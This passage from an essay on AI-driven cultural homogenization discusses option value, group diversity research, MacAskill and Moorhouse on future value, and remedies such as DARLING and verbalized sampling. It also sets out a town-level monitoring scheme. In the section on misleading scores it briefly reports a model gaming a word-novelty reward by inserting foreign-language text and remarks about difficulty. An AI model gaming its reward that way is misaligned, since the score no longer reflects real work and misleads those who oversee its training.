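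The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide for cost-benefit analysts, points out that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty will never be resolved. In the example, if the next generation would know no more than this one, keeping the schools open would be worth 76, so the government should close them.

Option value also depends on the loss being irreversible, so it gives little reason to protect a prose style that anyone can revive from a library. Waiting can also be the worse choice, as it would be if keeping the schools open were worth less than 23 in this generation. Option value doesn't justify keeping child marriage, because the practice harms girls now and people could resume it if they ever found a reason to.

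Estimates of option value vary widely. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, the cost of committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what people would pay. For languages, option value probably depends on how much linguists and speakers still have to discover, so it should be higher for an unrecorded language in Amazonia than for one with several good dictionaries.

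### Whether variety helps people solve problems

MacAskill's case for exploration depends on people with different outlooks correcting mistakes that a uniform group would keep. Research on how groups solve problems partly supports this, but only if the groups also learn from one another.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between two treatments. Each scientist used whichever treatment looked better, saw some colleagues' results and updated their beliefs. When everyone saw all the results, a run of unlucky ones could lead them all to abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collected the evidence that would have corrected them. Zollman compares this to the history of stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers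 until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s.

Simulated scientists who shared their results with fewer colleagues took longer but were right more often. Scientists who began with strong opinions also did better, because they kept testing unpopular treatments. But when scientists had both strong opinions and few colleagues to share results with, they disagreed for too long and did worse. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, for instance because the treatments are almost equally good and data are scarce. Many moral questions are hard in this way, but they have no outcome as clear as a patient's recovery to show who was right.

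In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd had equal-sized groups of people combine ingredients to invent remedies for a virtual disease. Players could improve their remedies along two separate paths, and the best remedies required discoveries from both. In fully connected groups, players copied whoever was doing best, so everyone soon followed the same path. Partly connected groups were split into small subgroups that occasionally exchanged members. These groups kept exploring both paths and invented complex remedies that no fully connected group produced.

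The exchange of members mattered as much as the separation. If the subgroups had never mixed, a subgroup that had followed only one path would have had to discover the other by itself. Similarly, the ten cultures in the earlier calculation could not correct one another's mistakes because they were isolated.

A better-known but weaker argument for variety comes from *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), in which Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated agents searching for the highest number on a ring of 2,000 random numbers. Each agent had three step sizes, such as 1, 5 and 11. It checked the numbers that many places ahead and moved whenever it found a higher one. Agents searched in turn, each starting where the last had got stuck. Ten randomly chosen agents did slightly better than the ten best individuals, because the best had similar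 step sizes and tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem with the same conclusion. The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that its assumptions almost contain that conclusion. The theorem assumes a pool of agents so large that the "best" team consists of copies of one agent, who sometimes gets stuck. It also assumes that wherever one agent gets stuck, some other agent can make progress, so a large enough random team always finds the best solution. The theorem therefore shows only that a team that never gets stuck beats copies of an agent who sometimes does. Thompson also argued that the random team won the simulation because of its randomness rather than its diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer (2019) answered this second criticism in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* with simulations in which diversity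 did explain the advantage.

The theorem therefore doesn't justify preferring varied teams to skilled ones in general, but people in a model monoculture partly resemble its extreme case, a team of copies. They could all miss the same solution, however good the model is.

These results support having several separate groups, but not nearly as many as there are languages. Suppose each group has an independent 20% chance of solving a problem. Ten groups give an 89% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and twenty give almost 99%, so another seven thousand would hardly raise the chance.

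The groups could also all speak the same language, as long as they did not immediately copy one another. Language barriers help by slowing that copying. If AI translation removes the barriers, the world could keep its languages and still lose much of the separation that made them useful for solving problems. But if the groups are almost completely cut off from one another, translation would help them.

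### Whether good futures are a narrow target

The value of variety for the long-term future depends on how easily humanity could reach a future close to the best possible. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that reaching such a future would be hard. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy and free people can choose among many cultures, have ended war and have restored the natural world. They think even this could fall far short of the best achievable future.

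One reason is that the values of different goods may multiply rather than add up. If so, a very low score on one makes the total very low, however high the others are. MacAskill and Moorhouse name diversity as a possible factor, alongside happiness and autonomy, and suggest that a future of happy, free clones could be far from ideal. The table uses invented scores from 0 to 1 to show why it matters how the factors combine.

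| | Happiness | Freedom | Variety | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied future | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.729 |
| Uniform future | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.081 |

The uniform future loses 30% if value is the average of the scores and 89% if it is their product. But multiplication can give variety much less weight than the other scores. If the variety score is first raised to the power of 0.1, the loss is only about 20%. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer multiplication as a toy model, not as a finding about what is valuable.

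They measure how good a future is by the gambles worth taking to improve on it, which gives readers a way to test their own views. Suppose the choice is between a guaranteed future in which everyone is happy and free but follows the same way of life, and a gamble between immediate extinction and a varied future that is just as happy and free. Someone who prefers the gamble only when the risk of extinction is below 10% thinks uniformity removes 10% of the future's value. Someone who thinks it removes half would have to consider a coin toss between variety and extinction as good as the uniform world. Probably few people who regret the loss of languages would go that far.

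Moral views that rate only a small range of futures as close to the best don't always favor variety, either. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such views "fussy" and argue that many moral views fit this description. One example is any view on which value keeps rising in proportion to the resources people use well. On such a view, the best future would repeat the single most valuable arrangement of matter as many times as possible, across some 20 billion galaxies, and so could be extremely uniform. Someone with this view could want many cultures now to help find that arrangement, but might see no reason to keep them afterward.

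### Whether different cultures would find the target

If only a few possible futures are very good, people will probably reach one only by aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, asks whether people who reflected carefully would come to agree on which futures those are. The answer affects how much value a single worldwide culture would lose.

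| If this is true | What a single worldwide culture would lose |
|---|---|
| Most decent futures are almost as good as the best | Little, apart from the value variety has for its own sake |
| The target is narrow, but people from almost any culture would find it and aim for it | Little, as long as they kept reflecting |
| The target is narrow, and only some traditions lead people to it | Possibly most of the future's value |
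| No target is correct for everyone | Perhaps nothing by its own standards, but a great deal by those of the vanished cultures |

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that present agreement shows people's values will converge. People everywhere want health, wealth and freedom, but these help with almost any goal, so the agreement may end once people have plenty of them. People also conform under pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. And people have hardly begun to reflect on their values, so views that are close now could still end up far apart.

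If moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks, people may find the truth so strange that they refuse to act on it. If moral claims are not independently true or false, reflection leaves many questions open, such as which experiences are best and how to weigh them against other goods. People who start from different intuitions then have little reason to reach the same answers.

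Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. By trading, even a small minority with the right values could secure a very good future, but only if it still existed and had something to offer. They warn that if a few people hold all the power, the right view is less likely to be represented.

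Variety could matter most in the search for the right moral view. Suppose each moral tradition has an independent 1% chance of leading its followers to that view. The chance that anybody holds it is then 1% with one tradition and 63% with 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real traditions borrow from one another, so the gain would be smaller.

Variety also has a downside, because groups with different values can threaten one another. Someone who doesn't care about animals could extort resources from someone who does by threatening to mistreat animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill think even a few threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the future's value.

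Their conclusions also support cultural variety less than MacAskill's earlier writing would suggest. They think humans are fairly unlikely to converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens. They think it more likely that either almost nobody converges or a reasonably large share of humans, AIs and aliens do. They recommend acting mainly on the assumption that this broad convergence is possible, because our actions could then do more good. But if beings that different can reach the same view, a person's original culture probably matters little. The danger of a single worldwide culture would then be that it stopped people from reflecting, which free speech and open argument might prevent.

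### A comparison with extinction

The expected loss from narrowing is the chance that it becomes severe, times the chance that severe narrowing is permanent, times the share of the future's value that it would then destroy. The following figures are an illustration, not estimates:

50% × 2% × 10% = 0.1%

Extinction destroys all of the future's value, so a 0.1% risk of extinction has the same expected loss. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at about 0.1%. A permanent 10% loss would be too small to count as an existential catastrophe under either threshold Greaves suggests, but on these figures it would deserve about as much attention as that nuclear risk if it were equally easy to prevent.

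People disagree about all three inputs, but more about some than others. Each row of the next table changes one input and leaves the other two unchanged. The ranges are also illustrative and roughly reflect the positions described so far.

| Input | Low | High | Expected loss | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of severe narrowing | 20% | 90% | 0.04% to 0.18% | 4.5 |
| Chance that it is then permanent | 0.1% | 20% | 0.005% to 1% | 200 |
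| Share of the future's value lost | 0.1% | 90% | 0.001% to 0.9% | 900 |

The disagreement comes mostly from the share of value lost, and next from the chance of permanence. The expected loss is equivalent to a one in five million risk of extinction when all three inputs are at their lowest, and to a risk of about one in six when all three are at their highest.

Someone who agrees with McWhorter that the loss is mainly aesthetic would choose the low figure for value. Someone might choose the high figure because they think variety multiplies the value of everything else, as in the table where the uniform future lost 89%, or because they value variety only as a means to other things. To illustrate the second reason, suppose humanity has a 10% chance of a future worth 91 and will otherwise get one worth 1, so the expected value is 10. If uniformity removed the chance of the better future, the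 expected value would fall to 1, a 90% loss, even though the most likely future would be unchanged.

Such losses of opportunity are important on MacAskill's own figures. If humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster this century but would then achieve only 10% of what it could, eliminating the risk of disaster would gain 2% of the best possible value. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would gain as much. People who accept these figures can take narrowing seriously without thinking it likely to ruin the future, but they need a reason to think variety would improve humanity's chances by at least a few percentage points.

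More studies of essays, news and opinions would mainly improve the estimate of how likely severe narrowing is, and that estimate contributes least to the disagreement. Someone who thinks a happy, free and uniform world is almost as good as a varied one, and who doubts that variety helps people find anything much better, should rank narrowing low even if it is certain and permanent. The calculation also leaves out people who value each language as irreplaceable.

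## Which remedies work, and how to measure them

Developers know how to make one model's answers more varied without making them worse. It is much less clear that this makes the model's users more varied, and researchers have tested only a few remedies on people.

### Rewarding variety during training

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only quality, so a model learns to repeat its highest-scoring answer and drops others that are nearly as good. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed the reward. Their method, DARLING, has the model answer each request eight times. A second program, trained on human judgments, then groups the answers that mean the same thing. Each answer earns

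reward = quality × share of the other answers that mean something different

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of these differs from two of the other three jokes, so it keeps two-thirds of its quality score. If one had a quality score of 0.9, it would drop to 0.6, below a joke with its own idea and a quality score of 0.7.

The researchers trained two of Meta's Llama models on 10,000 requests from real conversations. The table shows the average number of distinct answers each model gave when it answered the same request repeatedly.

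| Model | Before training | Trained for quality only | Trained with DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |

DARLING did not lower quality. On a standard test in which GPT-4o compares answers, the smaller model's win rate rose from 31.9% to 48.7% with training for quality only and to 55.2% with DARLING. When asked for one website that sells leather wallets, the larger model had recommended Amazon all four times. After DARLING, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

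Most of the extra work falls on the developer, who has to build the second program and retrain the model. Users still get one answer. But AI judges scored the quality of the writing, and the researchers didn't test whether people who used the model wrote more varied text.

### Asking for a range of answers

Users can't retrain a model, but they can change their prompts. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed asking for several answers and the probability of each. When a user asks for one joke, a model tends to give the most typical one. When the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the most typical response is a spread of jokes, which is closer to the variety in the text the model first learned from.

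When asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", one model kept writing about a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's curt email, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapsed behind his turntables.

Verbalized sampling raised a software measure of variety in poems, stories and jokes to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. People also rated pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Their rating for stories rose from 2.74 with ordinary requests to 3.06 with verbalized sampling, and their rating for jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01.

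Most of the gain for jokes came from asking for more than one, since a plain request for a list scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that asking for probabilities added little. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage was 92.8% with a plain request for many answers and 87.2% when the request also asked for probabilities. People who want variety can therefore ask for a list and leave out the probabilities.

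Users then have to read the list, and quality may drop somewhat, though less with larger models. The method also depends on people wanting variety, and someone who needs an email to their landlord has no reason to ask for five versions.

### Training on the preferences of many groups

Pluralistic alignment means training models to reflect disagreement among people instead of averaging it away. This takes more than varied answers, since a model could give ten different answers to a question about grief and still omit the one a religious person would want. In their survey of 70 works, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that researchers use the term for three separate aims. Their example is a question about whether a city should have more car-free streets. A model might describe every main position people hold. It might answer faithfully from a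 viewpoint the user specifies, such as that of people with limited mobility. Or it might give each position as often as people hold it, so that a view with 30% support appears in 30% of its answers. A model's success at one of these aims is not evidence that it succeeds at the others.

All three require data about what different people want. Collecting it usually means asking raters to choose among answers that a model has written, so they can't choose a view that the model never expresses. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed how serious this problem is by asking 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers that expressed different values, and giving the same requests to 21 models. The values in the models' English answers matched the preferences of only 41% of participants.

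When a model wrote four answers in the ordinary way, on average 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. When the researchers asked a single model for four answers "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. For answers that emphasized economic and physical security, it rose from 30% to 53%. Models trained on choices among these broader sets learned the different values much better. In this respect, one model with the new instruction did better than ordinary answers from all 21 models combined. The researchers used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the five countries, which any developer can use.

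The two dimensions of value tested are broad, and a model could cover both while ignoring most of what makes one tradition different from another. But the remedy is cheap for a company that already pays raters, because the company only has to change which answers they see.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to include many viewpoints in one answer. The reward depended on how many viewpoints from a reference list the answer covered and how distinct those viewpoints were. Training raised the average coverage score of a model with 3 billion parameters from 16.6 to 46.7, while asking the untrained model for several perspectives raised it only to 27.2. However, another model wrote the reference viewpoints, which people then reviewed, so a high score partly reflects agreement with that model.

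An accurate average can also hide large errors about each group. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the groups' views still correctly predicts that half the population prefers A. If the groups were city residents and villagers, a user who asked what villagers think would get the views of city residents.

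### Why varied answers may not produce varied users

Most of these results describe what models write, not what people do with the answers. Suppose a model used to give everyone the same idea and now gives everyone the same list of five. If 80% of users take the first idea and 5% take each of the others, the chance that two users have the same idea is 65% (0.8² plus four times 0.05²). If users chose evenly among the five, it would be 20%. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers who could see five GPT-4 ideas produced stories almost as alike as those of writers who could see one.

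DARLING has an advantage over a list because two users who each ask once are more likely to get different answers, even if both accept whatever they get. To measure how much this helps, researchers could give half of a group of writers a model trained with DARLING and the other half the original model, then compare the finished texts.

The closest existing test is by Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*. They had people write very short stories and propose scientific hypotheses, such as why the stars might be disappearing, and collected 50 texts per task for each way of working with AI. When people worked with a single model, their texts were more alike than those people wrote alone, whether the person or the AI wrote the first draft and the other finished it. Both arrangements kept more variety than copying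 the AI's answer. Mixing models and personas reduced the loss, and so did letting people discuss ideas back and forth with the AI. This is evidence that more varied AI can make its users' writing more varied, at least in short creative tasks.

### Personal assistants

Personalization is meant to preserve differences between people by adapting the model to each of them. This can work in theory, since Thejaswi and colleagues proved that authors can stay distinct if each one's model learns mainly from that author's writing. But an assistant may learn a person's writing style without learning how the person thinks. If personalized assistants all took their arguments from the same underlying model and adapted only the phrasing to each user, style would stay varied while ideas converged.

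Personalization may even increase people's reliance on the model. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), access to an AI assistant raised the share of AI text that writers used by about 0.3, and personalizing the assistant added about 0.05 more. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) reports that personalized help weakened writers' sense of autonomy and ownership, although it made their word choice more precise. In the study by Matz and colleagues, personalized agents also narrowed each person's choices.

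A company that personalizes its models must collect people's writing, which some users will reasonably refuse to share. Personalization can protect style better than ideas, so a company that offers it as a remedy should measure its effect on both.

### Thinking before asking

People can also keep their own ideas by working them out before they consult AI. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for ideas in support of claims about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half first had to write three ideas alone. The average similarity between participants' ideas and the AI's was 0.90 in the group that started with AI and 0.65 in the group that started alone. People who started alone also produced more ideas but took about 24% longer on average.

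This shows that people stayed more independent of the model. The researchers didn't measure whether people differed more from one another, and the variety within each person's list did not change significantly. The similarity score counted shared words, so some of the gap may come from phrasing.

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared stories with one another. Each story went through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision, with a different contributor at each stage. Chains made up only of AI produced more creative but less varied stories than chains of people. The researchers then replaced the AI with a person in one role at a time. A human planner made the stories more varied, the added variety lasted through all the later AI stages, and raters still found the stories as creative as those from AI alone. Human revision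 also added variety but made the stories less creative, while human writing or reviewing added much less variety. With 333 participants and 427 stories, this is some of the best evidence for any remedy, and it suggests that a person who decides what a story is about can leave more of the wording to a model without losing that variety.

It is hard to get people to do the planning themselves, because they often want help with that part most. Rewards may help. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that people who had an incentive to be original produced more varied texts with AI. However, those who relied heavily on its suggestions still wrote similar texts, and people with more experience of AI tended to rely on it more. Teachers could already apply this remedy by giving marks for unusual arguments, which would require only the time to judge originality.

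### A choice of providers

More competition may not cure monoculture, because models from different companies already resemble one another. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI assistance affects writers by analyzing essays by 247 people in the United States and Britain. They wrote alone, with one assistant, or with two assistants that had different roles, such as raising counterarguments and checking evidence.

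| Help | Average similarity of ideas |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| One assistant, either Claude or ChatGPT | 0.748 |
| Claude and ChatGPT together, in different roles | 0.737 |

The researchers randomly assigned each person in the one-assistant group to Claude or ChatGPT, which made the group resemble a market with two providers. Its members' ideas were still more alike than those of people who wrote alone, so spreading users across companies did not prevent the narrowing.

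Using both assistants seemed to prevent it, but the difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance (*p* = .065). The experiment also can't show whether any benefit came from the second company's assistant or from the second role. Two copies of ChatGPT with different roles might do just as well. People with two assistants were more likely to feel overwhelmed or confused, so few may choose to work this way.

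A government that wants competition to protect variety probably has to do more than increase the number of companies, because new companies that train on the same web pages are likely to build similar models.

### Commitments without numbers

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity and to help people without making their views more alike. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, focuses more on fairness within a conversation. Under it, models should accurately describe the significant views on a contested question and explain the strongest arguments for each. A model could follow that rule perfectly and still give the same balanced essay to a hundred million people.

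UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. It encourages governments to examine how translation software and voice assistants affect human language, and to address harms such as the declining use of endangered languages and local dialects.

None of the three commits anyone to a numerical target for homogenization that an outsider could check. They set no baseline, acceptable level of similarity or deadline, so the public couldn't tell a company that tried hard and failed from one that didn't try.

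A company could easily write promises that outsiders could test within a day. It could publish 200 open-ended requests and promise that the average similarity between its model's answers would not rise from one release to the next. It could also promise that at least half of its sets of four answers would include one expressing traditional values. But both promises concern only the model, and a company under pressure to meet a target may find ways to do so without adding real variety.

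### Scores that can mislead

Four answers to how to cool a city might be "plant trees", "put saplings along roads", "add leafy cover" and "grow urban woodland". A score based on vocabulary would rate them as completely different because they share no words, but the effective number of ideas is 1.

DARLING's developers saw a model exploit such a score in an experiment that rewarded unusual sequences of words instead of different meanings. On mathematics problems, the model often earned the reward by adding text in another language or remarks about how hard the problem was. Making a model choose its words more randomly is also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues' five-country study found that more randomness did not consistently widen the range of values in the answers. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that only some kinds of added randomness made a model's product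 ideas more varied. Giving the model varied starting points related to the task worked as well as human guidance.

Scores can also understate variety. Fu and colleagues found that their software sometimes treated different viewpoints as the same because both repeated phrases from the question. They reduced the problem by hiding those words before scoring. Even an accurate score of meaning doesn't show whether the added variety has any basis in real people's lives or is only superficial, a question Sourati and colleagues raise in their review.

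Neither the number of languages a model supports nor the amount of text in each that it was trained on measures how many people speak those languages, though both are tempting targets. A company could train its next model on ten times as much text in a language without persuading any parents to pass the language on to their children.

A score for a whole population can also rise before it falls. Nguyen and colleagues show that if a share *x* of people use AI,

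variety = (1 − *x*)² × *H* + *x*² × *A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *M*

where *H* is the average difference between two people who don't use AI, *A* the average difference between two who do, and *M* the average difference between a user and a non-user. Take invented values of 1 for *H*, 0.5 for *A* and 1.1 for *M*. Variety rises to 1.01 when 20% of people use AI, because the users' style is new. It falls to 0.93 at 50% and 0.61 at 90%. An official who checked only at the start would conclude that AI was making the culture richer.

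### A monitoring scheme

A good scheme would measure people, compare them with others who use little AI, and commit the government to a response before anyone sees the results. For example, suppose a region has 40 towns where many families speak a minority language, and the government plans to provide AI assistants in schools and libraries but can't supply every town at once. It could draw lots to choose 20 towns that get them now, while the other 20 wait three years.

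Drawing lots makes the two groups of towns similar on average in income, age and everything else. People in the waiting towns can still use chatbots at home, so the gap between the groups will understate the effect of AI. This is why surveyors ask everyone how much they use AI, and it is one reason to have a baseline from before 2022 as well. The region can build that baseline from old examination essays, past opinion surveys, and records of which languages children spoke when they started school.

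Each year the region takes four measurements. Sixteen-year-olds write a letter and an argument by hand, without AI, so that the results reflect changes in the pupils rather than in their tools. Readers group the letters by their openings and the arguments by their main point, without knowing which town each came from. Adults answer the same questions about religion, family and authority as in earlier surveys. Teachers record how many children of minority-language speakers can hold a conversation in that language when they start school.

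The figures below are invented results from the third year. The shortfall is the percentage by which the towns with assistants fall below the waiting towns.

| Measure | Before AI | Towns with assistants | Waiting towns | Shortfall | Threshold for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style: effective number of letter openings | 20 | 14 | 18 | 22% | 25% |
| Ideas: effective number of main arguments | 12 | 9.6 | 11.4 | 16% | 10% |
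| Stated values: chance that two adults disagree | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 2.5% | 10% |
| Transmission: speakers' children who learn the language | 60% | 57% | 58% | 1.7% | 3% |

The thresholds differ because some losses are easier to reverse than others. Pupils can relearn an old way of opening a letter, so the region tolerates a large shortfall in style. It tolerates only a very small one in transmission, because the effect compounds. A 3% shortfall in every generation would leave about 9% fewer speakers after three generations than there would otherwise have been.

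In this example, only ideas have crossed the threshold. The number of arguments has fallen from its pre-AI level by 20% in the towns with assistants and by 5% in the waiting towns. Without the waiting towns to compare against, the region would have blamed the assistants for the whole 20%, when part of the fall could have come from a new syllabus or from AI that pupils use at home.

A measure will sometimes cross its threshold by chance. If each of the four has a 5% probability of a false alarm in a given year, the probability of at least one is about 19%. The region therefore acts only when the same measure crosses its threshold two years in a row. If errors are independent from year to year, this lowers the probability of a false alarm to about 1% for any pair of years.

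The response should also test whether the remedy works. Suppose the region had promised that, if ideas narrowed, schools in ten of the 20 towns with assistants would require pupils to plan their essays before using AI. If the number of arguments then recovered in those ten towns but not in the other ten, the region would have good evidence that the remedy works and could extend it. If the number recovered in neither group, the region could try another remedy.

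Under this scheme, pupils in the waiting towns go without the assistants for up to three years, and some would have learned more with them. The comparison ends after three years unless some towns agree to wait longer. Three years is long enough to detect changes in essays, but probably too short to detect much change in how parents speak to their children. To measure transmission, the region would have to keep its records for decades and compare families by how much AI they use, which is weaker evidence because those families differ in other ways.
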